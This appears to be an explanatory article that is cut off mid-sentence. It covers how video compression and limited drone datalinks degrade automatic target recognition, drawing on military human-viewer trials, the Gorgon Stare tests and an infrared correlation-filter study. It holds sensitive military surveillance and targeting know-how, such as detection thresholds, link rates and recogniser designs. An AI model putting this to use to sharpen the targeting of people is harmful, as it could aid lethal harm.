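# How video compression and limited datalinks affect machine recognition of targets

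## How drone video is compressed, sent and scored

Full-motion video is continuous video from an aircraft, which analysts watch live or review later. Software can also search it. A detector marks each person or vehicle in an image with a box, a class and a confidence score. The military calls software that finds and identifies targets in sensor data automatic target recognition. The detector often runs on the ground, because a small drone cannot carry the processors that the best detectors need. The video reaches the ground over the downlink, a radio or satellite connection that usually has room for only a small fraction of what the camera produces. An encoder on the aircraft therefore compresses the video, a decoder on the ground rebuilds it, and the detector works on the rebuilt version.

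The rebuilt frames differ from what the camera captured. Many computer vision methods assume clean input, as *UAV-Based Human Body Detector Selection and Fusion for Geolocated Saliency Map Generation* (Rudol, Doherty and colleagues, 2024) points out in the context of drones that search for missing people. Video sent over a narrow link does not meet that assumption.

### The size of the problem

A camera that produces 1920 x 1080 pixel frames 30 times a second generates about 746 megabits per second (Mbps) of uncompressed video (1920 x 1080 x 30 x 12). Each pixel needs 12 bits on average, with 8 for its brightness and 4 for its share of two colour channels, which each store one 8-bit value for every four pixels.

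Streams can be compared by bits per pixel, which is the bitrate (the amount of data per second of video) divided by the number of pixels per second. Video of 1024 x 576 pixels at 30 frames a second has about 17.7 million pixels per second. At 1 Mbps, that is 0.057 bits per pixel, roughly 1/212 of the original 12. At 50 kilobits per second (kbps), it is 0.0028, or one bit for every 354 pixels, and each frame averages about 208 bytes. Rudol and colleagues tested detectors on video of this size at bitrates from 20 Mbps down to 50 kbps.

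### What the encoder throws away

A codec is a method for compressing and decompressing video. H.264 is the most common, H.265 is its successor, and VP9 is a royalty-free alternative. According to estimates given by Rudol and colleagues, H.265 needs up to 50% less data than H.264 for comparable quality, and VP9 needs 20 to 50% less. All three compress video in the same basic way.

The encoder cuts each frame into blocks, 16 x 16 pixels in H.264 and up to 64 x 64 in the other two. It predicts each block from neighbouring pixels in the same frame or from a patch of a frame it has already coded. If it uses a patch from another frame, it stores a motion vector, which records where in that frame the patch lies. It then subtracts the prediction from the real block and keeps only the difference, called the residual. A good prediction leaves a residual close to zero, which takes very few bits to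 send.

Next, the encoder transforms the residual into a sum of fixed patterns, ranging from a flat patch through broad gradients to fine checks, with one number (a coefficient) for the strength of each pattern. Nearly all the information survives up to this point. Quantisation then discards some of it by dividing each coefficient by a step size and rounding the result to a whole number. In H.264, a setting called the quantisation parameter runs from 0 to 51, and the step size doubles with every increase of six, reaching 26 at a setting of 32. Finally, the encoder packs the rounded numbers into fewer bits without further loss.

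Compression can erase small targets. Suppose a block of 8 x 8 pixels holds flat ground, which the encoder predicts perfectly, and a target of 2 x 2 pixels that is 10 brightness levels lighter than the ground (on a scale of 0 to 255). The residual is four pixels of 10 and sixty of zero. In the standard transform, a single pixel adds at most a quarter of its value to any one coefficient, so no coefficient can exceed 4 x 10 x 0.25 = 10. With a quantization step of 26, every coefficient below 13 rounds to zero, so the decoder shows only bare ground.

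If an object of the same contrast fills the block, all 64 pixels add up in the flat pattern, whose coefficient is 64 x 10 x 0.125 = 80. That rounds to three steps, and the decoder rebuilds the object 9.75 levels darker than the ground, close to the true difference of 10. Raising the contrast of the small target to 100 would also preserve part of it. The loss is therefore greatest for objects that are both small and faint, such as a person in drab clothing seen from high up. People in drone video are often small. Rudol and colleagues counted a person as small if they covered an area under 32 x 32 pixels, and in one of their 18 test clips 78% of the people were small.

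Movement also makes compression harder. When a drone flies steadily over a field, most blocks are shifted copies of parts of the previous frame, and one motion vector describes each block well. A small vehicle crossing the field shares its block with ground that moves differently. If the encoder picks the vector that suits the ground, the vehicle ends up in the residual, where quantisation can erase it or leave a ghost at its old position. Fast objects also blur and change shape between frames, and they may move further than the encoder searches, so the prediction is poor and the residual large. At 50 kbps and 30 frames per second, a 1024 x 576 frame has about 1,667 bits for its 2,304 blocks of 16 x 16 pixels. That is too few for large residuals, so the encoder has to copy most blocks from the previous frame without correction. The resulting visible errors, such as square blocks, smears and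 false edges, are called compression artifacts.

An operator can control compression in two ways. One is to set a target bitrate, and the encoder then coarsens its quantization steps until the stream fits. The other is to fix the quality with a constant rate factor (CRF), where a higher number means stronger compression, and let the bitrate vary. Researchers often use CRF in the laboratory, but a radio link limits the bitrate.

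### What the links carry

Distance, terrain and interference all limit a radio link. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *QoE Optimization for Semantic Self-Correcting Video Transmission in Multi-UAV Networks*, model the drone's downlink with the standard capacity formula

rate = B x log2(1 + S/N)

where B is the width of the channel in hertz, S the received signal power and N the noise plus interference. In a 10 MHz channel with a signal 15 times as strong as the noise, the ceiling is 40 Mbps. Double the distance in open air and the signal falls to a quarter, which brings the ceiling down to about 22 Mbps. Double it again and about 9.5 Mbps remain.

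Documented data rates span more than four orders of magnitude. Air Combat Command's *Communication Integration and Interoperability*, part of an undated US Air Force plan for long-endurance drones that appears from its contents to date from the 1990s, lists three links for the Predator: an analogue line-of-sight link with a range of about 100 nautical miles, a commercial satellite link for longer distances and a very slow UHF satellite link. For satellite links to surveillance aircraft in general, the satellite operator Intelsat calls at least 10 Mbps ideal for high-definition video. Antenna size partly limits the rate. Antennas are up to 1.2 metres across on the larger unmanned aircraft and much smaller on small ones, though Intelsat (2023) reports a test that sent high-definition video through a very small airborne antenna. The slowest link among these sources is the narrowband service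 on the vendor page *Drone & UAV Satellite Connectivity*, from Ground Control. The fastest civilian link is the short-range radio of the Mavic 2, an older camera drone, listed in *New Products*, a column from the American Society of Cinematographers (ASC).

| Link | Documented rate | Bits per pixel if it carried only 1024 x 576 video at 30 frames a second | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global Hawk, line of sight | 274 Mbps | 15.5 | Air Combat Command |
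| Mavic 2, up to 8 km | 40 Mbps | 2.3 | ASC |
| Surveillance aircraft by satellite, typical | 1 to 20 Mbps | 0.057 to 1.1 | Intelsat |
| Predator, line of sight | 4.5 Mbps | 0.25 | Air Combat Command |
| Very small airborne antenna, satellite test | 3.9 Mbps | 0.22 | Intelsat |
| Predator, Ku-band satellite | 1.544 Mbps | 0.087 | Air Combat Command |
| Iridium Certus 100 satellite service, up | 22 kbps | 0.0012 | Ground Control |
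| Predator, UHF satellite | 16 kbps | 0.0009 | Air Combat Command |

Global Hawk's line-of-sight link could carry such video uncompressed, though that aircraft sends still images. The vendors' numbers are best read as upper limits, since vendors don't advertise the rates they get when a hill blocks the signal. SecurityInformed, a trade outlet, relays a claim by the firm VideoSoft that it can send live video over Iridium from as little as 4 kbps, which is lower than any rate in the table. That is about 17 bytes per frame at 30 frames a second, so the result cannot be full-motion video in any ordinary sense.

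Video may travel over a slower link after it reaches the ground than the one that brought it down. Air Combat Command describes how ground stations sent Predator video to other headquarters over a classified network at 512 kbps, about a third of the satellite link's rate. The fidelity did not meet its users' minimum requirements. Video can therefore reach the detector at less than its transmitted quality, which is its quality when it reaches the ground after encoding, loss and decoding.

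Growing demand also strains the links. In *SATCOM Supply Versus Demand and the Impact on Remotely Piloted Aircraft ISR* (2016), Baghal, a US Air Force major, reviewed the supply of satellite communications for Predator and Reaper drones. She cites a 2010 Air Force plan to go from 45 to 65 daily patrols, which would have raised the required data rate by 600%, largely because of better sensors. She worried that a successful patrol could still lose useful video because there was no way to send it down.

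### Fitting a narrow link

There are three ways to fit video into a limited datalink: coarser quantisation, fewer pixels and fewer frames. Coarser quantisation keeps the resolution and frame rate but removes faint detail, as in the example above, and it can only reduce the bitrate so far. Xu (2026), in *Semantics First, Pixels Later*, found that below about 159 kbps a widely used H.265 encoder no longer matched the requested bitrate at full resolution. The block structure and motion vectors take up bits even when every residual is zero.

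Xu's test streams combine all three. At 1 Mbps and 300 kbps the video keeps its full size and 30 frames a second. At 100 kbps the scale drops to half, at 30 kbps the frame rate drops to 5, and at 10 kbps the video has a quarter of its scale and 2 frames a second. If a quarter of the scale means a quarter of both width and height, the 10 kbps stream has 240 times fewer pixels per second than the 1 Mbps stream but only 100 times less data. Each pixel therefore gets 2.4 times as many bits, and the frames can look quite clean. But a person who was 40 pixels tall is now 10, and a car at 15 metres per second moves 7.5 metres between frames instead of half a metre. Two experiments at 100 kbps may have tested quite different pictures, because the bitrate alone doesn't determine which of these losses a detector faces.

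An encoder with more time finds better predictions and gets more quality from the same bitrate, but a live link allows little time. Rudol and colleagues therefore used the fastest preset of their encoding software, and they describe the result as a worst case. Tests with a slow offline encoder will overstate the quality a live system gets at the same bitrate.

The throughput of an air-to-ground link can also vary dramatically over short periods, according to *H.264 Format/Bitrate/Quality Tradeoff Study* (Kopansky, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2010), a paper for a conference of the board that sets the US military's video standards. Some systems adjust the video bitrate to match, so the detector may get both good and bad frames within the same minute.

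### When packets go missing

The encoder codes a key frame without reference to any other frame. The predicted frames that follow it hold only motion vectors and residuals. A key frame and the frames that depend on it form a group of pictures. Some encoders also predict from later frames, but the receiver then has to wait for those frames, so live video often doesn't use this method.

This chain saves a lot of data but makes the stream fragile. With a key frame every two seconds at 30 frames a second, damage to the 20th frame can spread through the 40 that follow it, until the next key frame, because each one copies from a picture that is already wrong. Losing a key frame is worse, because the whole group can become impossible to decode and the video stalls, as Chen and colleagues note. Key frames are also the easiest to lose, since they are large and travel in many packets. If one fills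 15 packets and the link loses 1% of packets at random, the chance that all 15 arrive is 0.99 to the power of 15, or 86%, so about one key frame in seven would reach the ground incomplete.

More frequent key frames shorten the stalls but leave less bandwidth for everything else. Xu's low-latency streams instead used intra refresh, in which the encoder codes part of each frame without reference to earlier frames. This renews the whole picture over a short cycle, and no single frame is very large. Decoders can also hide a gap by repeating old pixels, which makes the video easier for a person to watch. But a detector may then report a vehicle where it was a second ago, and tracking software loses the frames it needs to link objects.

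### The recording and the stream

Many drones encode the same scene twice, once at high quality for a memory card and once for the datalink. The drone maker DJI's specifications for the Matrice 4T list a recording bitrate of up to 60 Mbps in H.264 or 40 Mbps in H.265, at resolutions up to 3840 x 2160. They list the live view as 1920 x 1080 at 30 frames a second, with no bitrate. The Mavic 2 records at up to 100 Mbps and transmits at up to 40 Mbps. The satellite company Viasat offers the same arrangement, with a low-bitrate live stream that adapts to the network and a full-quality recording that is stored locally.

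Rudol and colleagues used footage from the drone's memory card, recorded at 1920 x 1080, 60 frames a second and 60 Mbps. To simulate the datalink, they shrank the clips and re-encoded them at each test bitrate. This isolates the effect of compression well, but it leaves out packet loss and changes in throughput. Testing a detector on the original recordings would indicate how well it works on the aircraft or after the flight, but would reveal little about how well it works on video received over a 1 Mbps link.

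Most detectors resize each frame to a fixed input size, which removes more detail before detection starts. Some of the networks that Rudol and colleagues tested take 300 x 300 pixels, so a person 20 pixels tall in a 1024 x 576 frame shrinks to about 10 pixels.

### Counting what the detector finds

To score a detector, people first mark the real objects by hand. A detection usually counts as correct if its box overlaps a real one enough. A common rule requires the area the two boxes share to be at least half of the total area they cover. Small objects are also harder to match under this rule. Shifting a 10 x 10 box sideways by 4 pixels reduces the overlap to 0.43, which is a miss, while the same shift reduces the overlap of a 100 x 100 box only to 0.92.

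Precision is the share of reported detections that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects that the detector finds. Suppose a clip shows five people and the detector reports five boxes, here in order of confidence:

| Confidence | Correct? | Precision so far | Recall so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | yes | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| 0.90 | yes | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| 0.80 | no | 0.67 | 0.40 |
| 0.60 | yes | 0.75 | 0.60 |
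| 0.40 | no | 0.60 | 0.60 |

If the operator displays only boxes with a confidence of 0.5 or more, three of the four remaining boxes are correct, so precision is 0.75 and recall is 0.60. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 x 0.75 x 0.60 / (0.75 + 0.60) = 0.67. Average precision (AP) uses no confidence threshold. It adds up the precision at each newly found person, counts zero for people the detector never finds, and divides by the number of people: (1.00 + 1.00 + 0.75 + 0 + 0) / 5 = 0.55. Mean average precision (mAP) is the mean of AP over several object classes, and some benchmarks also average over stricter overlap rules.

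Compression can lower F1 without changing AP. Suppose the blurrier video lowers the confidence of the third correct box from 0.60 to 0.45 and changes nothing else. The boxes stay in the same order, so AP stays at 0.55. But the third correct box now falls below the operator's threshold, so that person is no longer shown, and recall falls to 0.40 and F1 to 0.50. A study that reports only AP can miss a loss that the operator would notice at once.

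Codec engineers score the picture itself. PSNR (peak signal-to-noise ratio) expresses the average squared pixel error in decibels, with higher values for smaller errors. SSIM (structural similarity) compares brightness, contrast and structure in small windows and reaches 1 for identical images. VMAF, which Netflix developed, combines several measurements into a score from 0 to 100 that aims to match human ratings. It may or may not also predict a detector's accuracy. An average over a whole frame can hide the loss of a small target. If a 1024 x 576 frame lost only the faint 2 x 2 target from the earlier example, its PSNR would be about 80 decibels, far above the 30 to 45 that is usual for compressed video.

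## Military trials of transmitted video with human viewers

The US military measured how low-bandwidth datalinks affect human viewers long before it measured their effect on software. Its early concern was jamming. Enemy radio noise does more harm to a wide video signal than to a narrow one, so engineers wanted drones to send as few bits as possible. The Army funded experiments to find out how few bits an operator could work with.

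### The Mini-RPV experiment

Agin, Hershberger and Lukosevicius (1980), in *Video Bandwidth Reduction/Compression Research for the Army Remotely Piloted Vehicle System*, tested twelve people at a mock ground station for the Army's planned small drone, the Mini-RPV (remotely piloted vehicle). The video had 256 x 262 pixels at 6 bits per pixel and 7.5 frames a second, or 3.02 Mbps uncompressed. A unit that RCA had developed for the drone could compress this at four strengths, up to 15:1, using a cosine transform related to the one in H.264.

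The researchers chose aerial photographs of upstate New York that resembled the Fulda Gap in Germany. They blended plastic models of tanks, armoured personnel carriers, self-propelled guns, trucks or jeeps into each photograph, either one vehicle or a group of ten. Each trial began with the target three TV lines (rows of the picture) tall, and the picture grew in 15 steps until the target was about 48 lines tall. At each step the viewer searched the picture, said whether anything looked like a target and, if so, pointed to it. Recognition meant naming the type of vehicle. The score was the number of lines on the target at the first correct answer, so a lower score is better.

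| Compression | Data rate | Bits per pixel | Lines needed to detect | Lines needed to recognise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None to 3.75:1 (three settings) | 3.02 to 0.80 Mbps | 6.0 to 1.6 | 4.7 | 9.3 |
| 7.5:1 | 0.40 Mbps | 0.8 | 7.5 | 13.2 |
| 15:1 | 0.20 Mbps | 0.4 | 12.5 | 22.3 |

According to the abstract of *Effects of Video Bandwidth Compression Processing on Operator Performance*, a conference paper with the same set-up, detection became significantly worse at 15:1 compression (0.20 Mbps) and recognition already at 7.5:1 (0.40 Mbps). The gap between the two tasks may be smaller than these thresholds suggest, because detection scores also rose at 7.5:1, from 4.7 to 7.5 lines, and twelve viewers may be too few to establish a difference of that size.

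With a fixed lens, the rise from 4.7 to 12.5 lines would require the drone to fly in to about 38% of the distance at which the operator could otherwise have detected the vehicle. If the operator zoomed in instead, each view would cover about a seventh as much ground.

Compression hurt detection only for vehicles that stood alone. Viewers found groups of ten at 3.1 to 3.5 lines at every compression setting. Half the viewers saw only groups, so the averages across all viewers understate the effect on lone vehicles. Working back from those averages, lone vehicles needed about 22 lines at 15:1 compression and about 6 at the milder settings. At 15:1, viewers found only 76% of the lone vehicles.

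In a second part, six people viewed lone vehicles with everything masked except a patch of ground 58 feet wide. They detected every vehicle at the first step, when it was three lines tall, even under the strongest compression. The compression had therefore made the vehicles hard to pick out from the rest of the scene, but viewers who knew where to look could still find them. A machine detector has the harder task because it has to search the whole frame.

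Haze made no reliable difference, which surprised the researchers. They simulated it by lowering the contrast between vehicle and ground to as little as 0.18, which on mid-grey ground is still roughly 23 brightness levels out of 255. That is more than twice the contrast of the small target that quantisation erased in the earlier example, so the experiment did not test targets that faint.

The viewers were also staff of Hughes Aircraft, the contractor that ran the study. They looked at still photographs, so they could not see the motion that makes a vehicle stand out from the ground to a person watching live video.

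The 0.20 and 0.40 Mbps thresholds do not carry over to a modern detector. The coder was much cruder than H.264, so 0.4 bits per pixel in 1980 gave a worse picture than it would now. The viewers could also use context that most detectors cannot. Agin and colleagues suspected that people recognised vehicles in groups more easily because they could compare their sizes, whereas a typical detector scores each box separately. The main score also left out false alarms, which lower a detector's precision. The findings most likely to hold for software are that recognition fails first for lone vehicles in a cluttered scene, and that naming a vehicle takes more detail than noticing it.

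### Frame rate, resolution and compression

Hershberger and Farnochi reviewed 19 reports on how operators perform with reduced-bandwidth video, some of them by Hershberger, in *Application of Operator Video Bandwidth Compression/Reduction Research to RPV System Design* (1981). Three studies with cosine coders found little or no loss at 1.5 to 2 bits per pixel. Two studies with other transforms found losses of 6 to 21% at 2 bits per pixel. In one test where Army image interpreters viewed photographs, the largest drop came between 2 bits and 1 bit per pixel.

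Frame rate had little effect, at least on finding targets. In an Army study that used video from the drone's field trials, operators detected vehicles at about the same range at 1, 3, 6, 10 and 30 frames a second. An Air Force study found no reliable difference in recognition between 1 and 23 frames a second. A third study tested rates as low as 0.23 frames a second, or about one frame every four seconds, and found no loss beyond the initial wait for a picture.

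In the second half of the work by Agin and colleagues, operators had to turn the camera to search an area larger than its view. Their search times improved rapidly between 0.12 and 1.88 frames a second and only slightly above that. To place a target near the centre of the picture with an ordinary control stick, they needed about 4 to 7.5 frames a second. A control that used on-screen symbols to show where the camera would point next reduced this to 0.12. Operators who steer using old pictures overshoot, and the symbols showed them how far the camera had already turned.

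Operators tolerated large data reductions from some techniques but not from others. In an Air Force test with large fixed targets such as bridges and refineries, operators did far better with a 256 x 256 picture at 1 bit per pixel than with a 512 x 512 picture at 0.5 bits, although the larger picture used twice as much data. Hershberger and Farnochi concluded that the total reduction does not predict performance, because each technique has its own point at which performance breaks down. Reducing the number of pixels can also hurt performance. Swistak (1979), in *Bandwidth Compression*, found that resolution had a significant effect on both detection and recognition and called it the most critical element.

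*UAV Imagery Frame Rate and Resolution Requirements Study*, by Swartz, Wallace and colleagues, tested how well operators could detect, recognise and track military targets in imagery from real drone missions. The study varied compression, frame rate and resolution, as well as the operators' experience and training. Operators did worse than a control group when either frame rate or resolution was lower. Lower frame rate reduced performance more on some measures, and lower resolution reduced it more on others. The abstract doesn't report the size of these losses or a separate result for compression, so it can't be used to set thresholds for compression, frame rate or resolution. The losses from low frame rate fit the older results if they came mainly from tracking, which depends on following an object from one frame to the next.

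The frame-rate results are the easiest of these to misapply to software. A detector that examines one frame at a time is no less accurate on each frame at a low frame rate, but it has fewer chances to detect a vehicle that trees hide half the time. A person who looks at one picture for four seconds can search it again, but the detector gains nothing from the extra time.

### Gorgon Stare

Thirty years after the Mini-RPV work, the Air Force tested Gorgon Stare, a system whose cameras produced far more imagery than its datalink could carry. Sierra Nevada Corporation built it as two pods for the MQ-9 Reaper drone. One pod held five daylight and four infrared cameras, which together covered an area the size of a small town, and the other held a processor.

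The link could not carry all of the video at full detail. For example, covering a square 4 kilometres on a side at half a metre per pixel, 8 bits per pixel and two frames a second would take about 1,000 Mbps, nearly four times the 274 Mbps of Global Hawk's line-of-sight link. The system therefore sent small cut-outs to troops with portable video terminals and larger partial views to ground stations. Everyone else had to wait for ground crews to download the recording after landing.

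The Air Force's 53rd Wing began testing Gorgon Stare in October 2010. After seven flights and 64 hours, the testers found the imagery unusable and stopped. McLeary (2011), in *"DO NOT" Field Gorgon Stare, USAF Evaluation Says*, attributes this to "stare-point wander", presumably drift in the cameras' aim. Testing resumed after changes to the software and the pod. FlightGlobal reports a total of 20 flights and 234 hours, while McLeary counts those as additional to the first seven flights.

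In a draft memo of 30 December 2010, testers of the Gorgon Stare surveillance system called it "not operationally effective" and recommended against sending it to Afghanistan. Winslow Wheeler, a defence budget analyst and frequent critic of the Pentagon, quoted the memo at length in *The Problems with the Gorgon Stare Surveillance System* (CounterPunch, 2011). By day, viewers on the ground could find and track vehicles but not people. With the infrared cameras, the picture was "marginally sufficient to track vehicles" and not good enough for people. Ground stations received two frames a second with a delay of 12 to 18 seconds, while troops in the field received their video 2 seconds late.

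A car at 15 metres per second travels 180 to 270 metres during a delay of 12 to 18 seconds. By the time an analyst at the ground station saw it approach a junction, it would already have turned. According to the older research, two frames a second should have been enough to detect a parked vehicle, so the trouble was mostly with moving objects.

Wheeler's list mixes failures of very different kinds, and only some of them belong to the link:

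| Fault | Likely origin |
|---|---|
| Two frames a second, arriving late | Link: Wheeler blames limited bandwidth for the slow receipt of data |
| Poorer images after a workaround for the bandwidth limit | Link |
| Missing frames, for a few seconds to several minutes | Unclear: link, processor or ground station |
| Weak infrared picture, with contrast that differed between the four cameras | Sensor |
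| A black triangle moving through the picture where camera views failed to join | Software |
| False map coordinates | Software |
| Better images available only after landing, and slow to download | Link and data handling |

The link may not have caused all of the 12 to 18 second delay. A signal takes only about a quarter of a second to reach the ground through a high-orbit satellite, so nearly all of the delay came from data queuing for the channel or from processing at either end.

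The most important failure was losing track of people, and its cause is the hardest to identify. The recording was better than the transmitted picture, so the link removed some detail that the cameras had captured. But if a person covered only one or two pixels even in the recording, a better link would not have helped. The testers could have settled this by having analysts track the same people in both videos. The quotations from the memo don't include such a comparison, the bitrate, or the number of people the viewers missed, so the trial is a poor guide to how a detector would have done on the same video.

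In a statement that Inside Defense reprinted, the Air Force disputed the memo's status more than its contents, describing the leaked document as a draft that testers had revised in January. The revised memo listed three issues, all with fixes in place: shortfalls in the technical manuals, the ground station's images and coordinates, and compatibility with the portable terminals. The Air Force expected no delay and promised not to field the system until the commander in Afghanistan accepted it. Inside Defense noted that the statement did not mention the trouble with tracking people or with tracking anything at night. The statement also omitted the frame rate.

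The programme office objected that the testers had gone beyond the system's specifications, saying it had designed Gorgon Stare for fairly flat ground with more vehicles. That defence is hard to reconcile with a plan to deploy the system to Afghanistan, but it may still explain the results, since the testers also noted that Gorgon Stare had no formal requirements.

David Deptula, a retired general who was the Air Force's intelligence chief until August 2010, told FlightGlobal that the test could not judge the system objectively because the testers had drawn mainly on the first part of the evaluation, when there were real problems, many of them procedural. His criticism would be fair if the quoted findings came from the early flights, but the memo's quotations do not show which flights produced them. The early flights took up 64 hours, at most about 27% of the total, and the testers reached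 their verdict after the changes.

The Air Force went ahead with deployment. General William Fraser, head of Air Combat Command, told a conference that the fixes were in place and the pods would deploy the next month, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. A later Air Force intelligence chief, General Larry James, called the first version "very successful in Afghanistan", but conceded in the same speech that its lower frame rate meant it was not equivalent to high-definition full-motion video. Troops may well have found video of a whole village at two frames a second useful even if they could not follow a person in it, so James's praise does not contradict the testers' finding about people.

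### Frozen video on the ground

Video can also go wrong after the link has delivered it. The Air Force Distributed Common Ground System (AF DCGS) is a network of 27 sites where analysts work on imagery from Predators, Reapers and other aircraft. *AF DCGS*, a chapter of the fiscal year 2015 annual report by the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, reported that full-motion video "continues to have problems with freezing and degraded images". An urgent problem report on the video software had been open since June 2014. Analysts relied instead on outside software that the Air Force did not plan to keep providing.

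The open report points to the ground software as at least part of the cause, but DOT&E did not measure how often the video froze or what analysts missed as a result. In a Department of Defense (2010) memo, DOT&E's director reported that an earlier version could not receive and exploit full-motion video, Global Hawk imagery and U-2 imagery at the same time. The director saw similar problems in the tests covered by the Department of Defense (2014) memo.

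As of 2017, DOT&E had no data on whether the faults remained, because the last phase of testing took place at Osan Air Base in South Korea, where the mission during the test did not involve full-motion video.

An analyst soon notices that a picture has frozen because nothing in it moves. When a decoder repeats old pixels to hide lost packets, those pixels mislead a detector. A frozen picture misleads it in the same way, but for as long as the freeze lasts.

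## The US Army study of infrared target recognition on H.264 video

The Army's 1980 experiments measured what people could find in compressed pictures. Kerekes, Vijaya Kumar and Sims instead tested target recognition software, running it on infrared video at seven levels of compression. They used H.264, a codec then two years old, and presented the results in Orlando in March 2005 as *Estimating performance limits for automatic target recognition in compressed video*. Kerekes and Vijaya Kumar worked at Carnegie Mellon University and Sims at the Army's missile research centre at Redstone Arsenal. All three expected the software to run at a remote site, on compressed video received over the datalink.

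Others had tried similar tests with older compression methods. Walls and Mahalanobis (1999), in *Performance of the MACH filter and DCCF algorithms*, ran the same family of recognisers on infrared images of a T72 tank and a BMP troop carrier after wavelet compression, which does not divide the picture into blocks.

### The videos

The collection held about 50 infrared sequences. A missile seeker camera on a helicopter filmed them as the helicopter flew towards one or more vehicles, including M60 tanks, Bradley fighting vehicles, armoured personnel carriers and trucks. A typical sequence had 250 to 300 frames of 128 x 128 pixels, or eight to ten seconds at 30 frames a second. Vehicles usually started at 3 to 5 pixels across and ended at 30 to 40. Some drove during the sequence, and a few changed direction. For every frame, the database records each target's name, position and bounding box.

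Kerekes and colleagues list the data rates for one sequence, L1816. The last two columns below are calculated from these rates. The final column gives the data rate that 1024 x 576 video at 30 frames a second, which has 36 times as many pixels, would need at the same number of bits per pixel.

| Label | Compression ratio, as published | Data rate | Bits per pixel | Same bits per pixel at 1024 x 576 |
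|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1:1 | 3,932 kbps | 8.0 | 142 Mbps |
| q10 | 4:1 | 1,075 kbps | 2.2 | 39 Mbps |
| q15 | 6:1 | 668 kbps | 1.4 | 24 Mbps |
| q20 | 13:1 | 310 kbps | 0.63 | 11 Mbps |
| q24 | 36:1 | 158 kbps | 0.32 | 5.7 Mbps |
| q26 | 50:1 | 115 kbps | 0.23 | 4.1 Mbps |
| q30 | 65:1 | 60 kbps | 0.12 | 2.2 Mbps |

Two of the published compression ratios don't match the data rates. The ratio is about 25:1 at 158 kbps, not 36:1, and about 34:1 at 115 kbps, not 50:1. The paper's charts also use slightly different labels (q0, q5, q10, q15, q20, q25 and q30), so the bitrate at q25 is uncertain. The rates for q15, q20 and q30 are consistent.

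The paper calls the q numbers step sizes, but they are probably H.264's quantisation parameter. In that case the actual step is about 3.5 at q15 and 20 at q30. The faint 2 x 2 target in the earlier worked example has a largest coefficient of 10, so it would survive at q15 but be close to rounding to zero at q30.

Even the strongest compression in the study was mild compared with what a narrow link requires. Predator's satellite link could carry only 0.087 bits per pixel at 1024 x 576. The comparison is rough, since small frames usually need more bits per pixel for the same quality. Video from this kind of flight is also hard to compress, because the whole scene expands as the helicopter approaches, and an encoder that predicts by shifting blocks can't reproduce that exactly.

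### How a correlation filter finds a tank

A correlation filter is a template, a small grid of numbers that responds strongly to one pattern. The software slides the template across the picture, and at each position it multiplies each number by the pixel beneath it and adds up the products. The sums form a new picture, called the correlation plane, in which a sharp peak marks a likely target.

A single row of pixels can show the effect. In the row 10, 10, 10, 20, 10, 10, 10, one warm pixel stands out from the ground. The template (-1, 2, -1) gives -10 + 40 - 10 = 20 when centred on the warm pixel, -10 at the pixels on either side, and 0 further out. If compression smears the same warmth over three pixels, making the row 10, 10, 13, 14, 13, 10, 10, the template gives 2 at each of those three pixels. The row contains as much heat as before, but the highest sum has fallen from 20 to 2.

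Fernandez, Boddeti and colleagues (2014) explain in *Zero-Aliasing Correlation Filters for Object Recognition* that a correlation filter finds and classifies an object in one pass, wherever it is in the scene, and that a Fourier transform reduces the computation needed to slide the filter across the image. For two 128 x 128 images, the number of multiplications drops from the order of 268 million to the order of 230,000.

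The simplest template is a copy of the target, but it fails if the target looks slightly different. Kerekes and colleagues tested two more elaborate designs. The OTSDF filter (optimal tradeoff synthetic discriminant function) combines many training images into one template, with an adjustable balance between sharp peaks and noise tolerance. The FPMRH filter (fractional power Mellin radial harmonic) needs only one training image because its designer can specify the range of target sizes it responds to. It also boosts weaker spatial frequencies, which sharpens the peaks.

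No single filter could work for a tank that grew from a speck to a quarter of the frame's width, so the researchers divided each sequence into stretches over which the target grew by the same factor and built one filter for each. For example, if a target grows eightfold and there are four filters, each covers growth of about 1.7 times. They then applied all the filters to every test frame.

The software measured a peak's sharpness by subtracting the average of the surrounding window from the peak's height and dividing the result by the window's standard deviation. A peak counted as a detection if this ratio exceeded a chosen threshold. A frame scored a correct detection if a detected peak lay inside the target's bounding box and a false alarm if one or more lay outside it, so a frame could score both.

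These rules are more lenient than the overlap rule for modern detectors because the software did not have to estimate the target's size. Ten false peaks in a frame also counted the same as one. The published definition of a miss is a frame with the target in view and no peaks, so a frame whose only peak was in the wrong place would count as a false alarm but not a miss. If the researchers applied that definition literally, their detection rates are somewhat too high.

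### Where recognition broke down

The researchers summarised each test by its detection rate at the threshold where the detection and false alarm rates add up to 100%. A detection rate of 90% therefore comes with a false alarm rate of 10%. If that rate counts frames, three frames a second would contain a false alarm, which an operator would be unlikely to tolerate.

Compression up to q15 (about 6:1) did little harm on any of the three sequences with published results, and in many cases recognition improved slightly. A plausible reason is that light quantisation removes some of the noise in infrared pictures along with the finest detail. In *Trends in Correlation-Based Pattern Recognition and Tracking in Forward-Looking Infrared Imagery*, Alam and Bhuiyan (2014) stress how noisy these pictures are. The gains could also be chance, because each sequence had only 125 to 150 test frames and two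 percentage points are about three frames.

Losses were much larger at q25 and q30. At q30 the peaks on the true target were closer in height to those on clutter and other vehicles, so any threshold resulted in more false alarms or more missed targets. Larger filter banks did better but required more computing.

The effect of compression depended on the scene. In sequence L1608, the target was an M60 tank, which a truck partly hid for 10 to 15 frames near the end. A bank of seven FPMRH filters recognised the tank almost perfectly at every compression level, and the smaller banks in the chart stayed above 82%. In L1816, no bank in the chart exceeded 80%, even on uncompressed video. The software therefore did better on the most compressed version of L1608 than on the original of L1816. A single compression limit such as 6:1 is a poor guide to a new scene, and three sequences out of about 50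 are too few to show how much the limit varies. The paper gives no reason for choosing those three.

### Predicting the loss without a recogniser

Building and running a recogniser for every compression setting takes a lot of work, and the recogniser may be the cause of a poor result. Engineers have therefore looked for measurements of the video that predict how much compression will harm recognition. In *Video compression quality metrics correlation with aided target recognition (ATR) applications* (1998), Grim and Szu argued that the usual formula relating data rate to distortion fails for wavelet compression at very low bitrates, so they measured the damage to tactical infrared video directly. They calculated PSNR for local areas, where the loss of a small target shows up, and added a "feature persistence measure", which tracks how much of a target's texture survives.

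Kerekes and colleagues proposed the Fisher ratio, a standard measure of how well two groups can be told apart. The first group consists of pictures of the target, cropped and centred. The second consists of background patches, 25 from each frame, plus pictures of any other vehicles in the scene. A set of weights, one for each pixel, turns every picture into a single number by the same multiply-and-add that a correlation filter performs. The ratio is then

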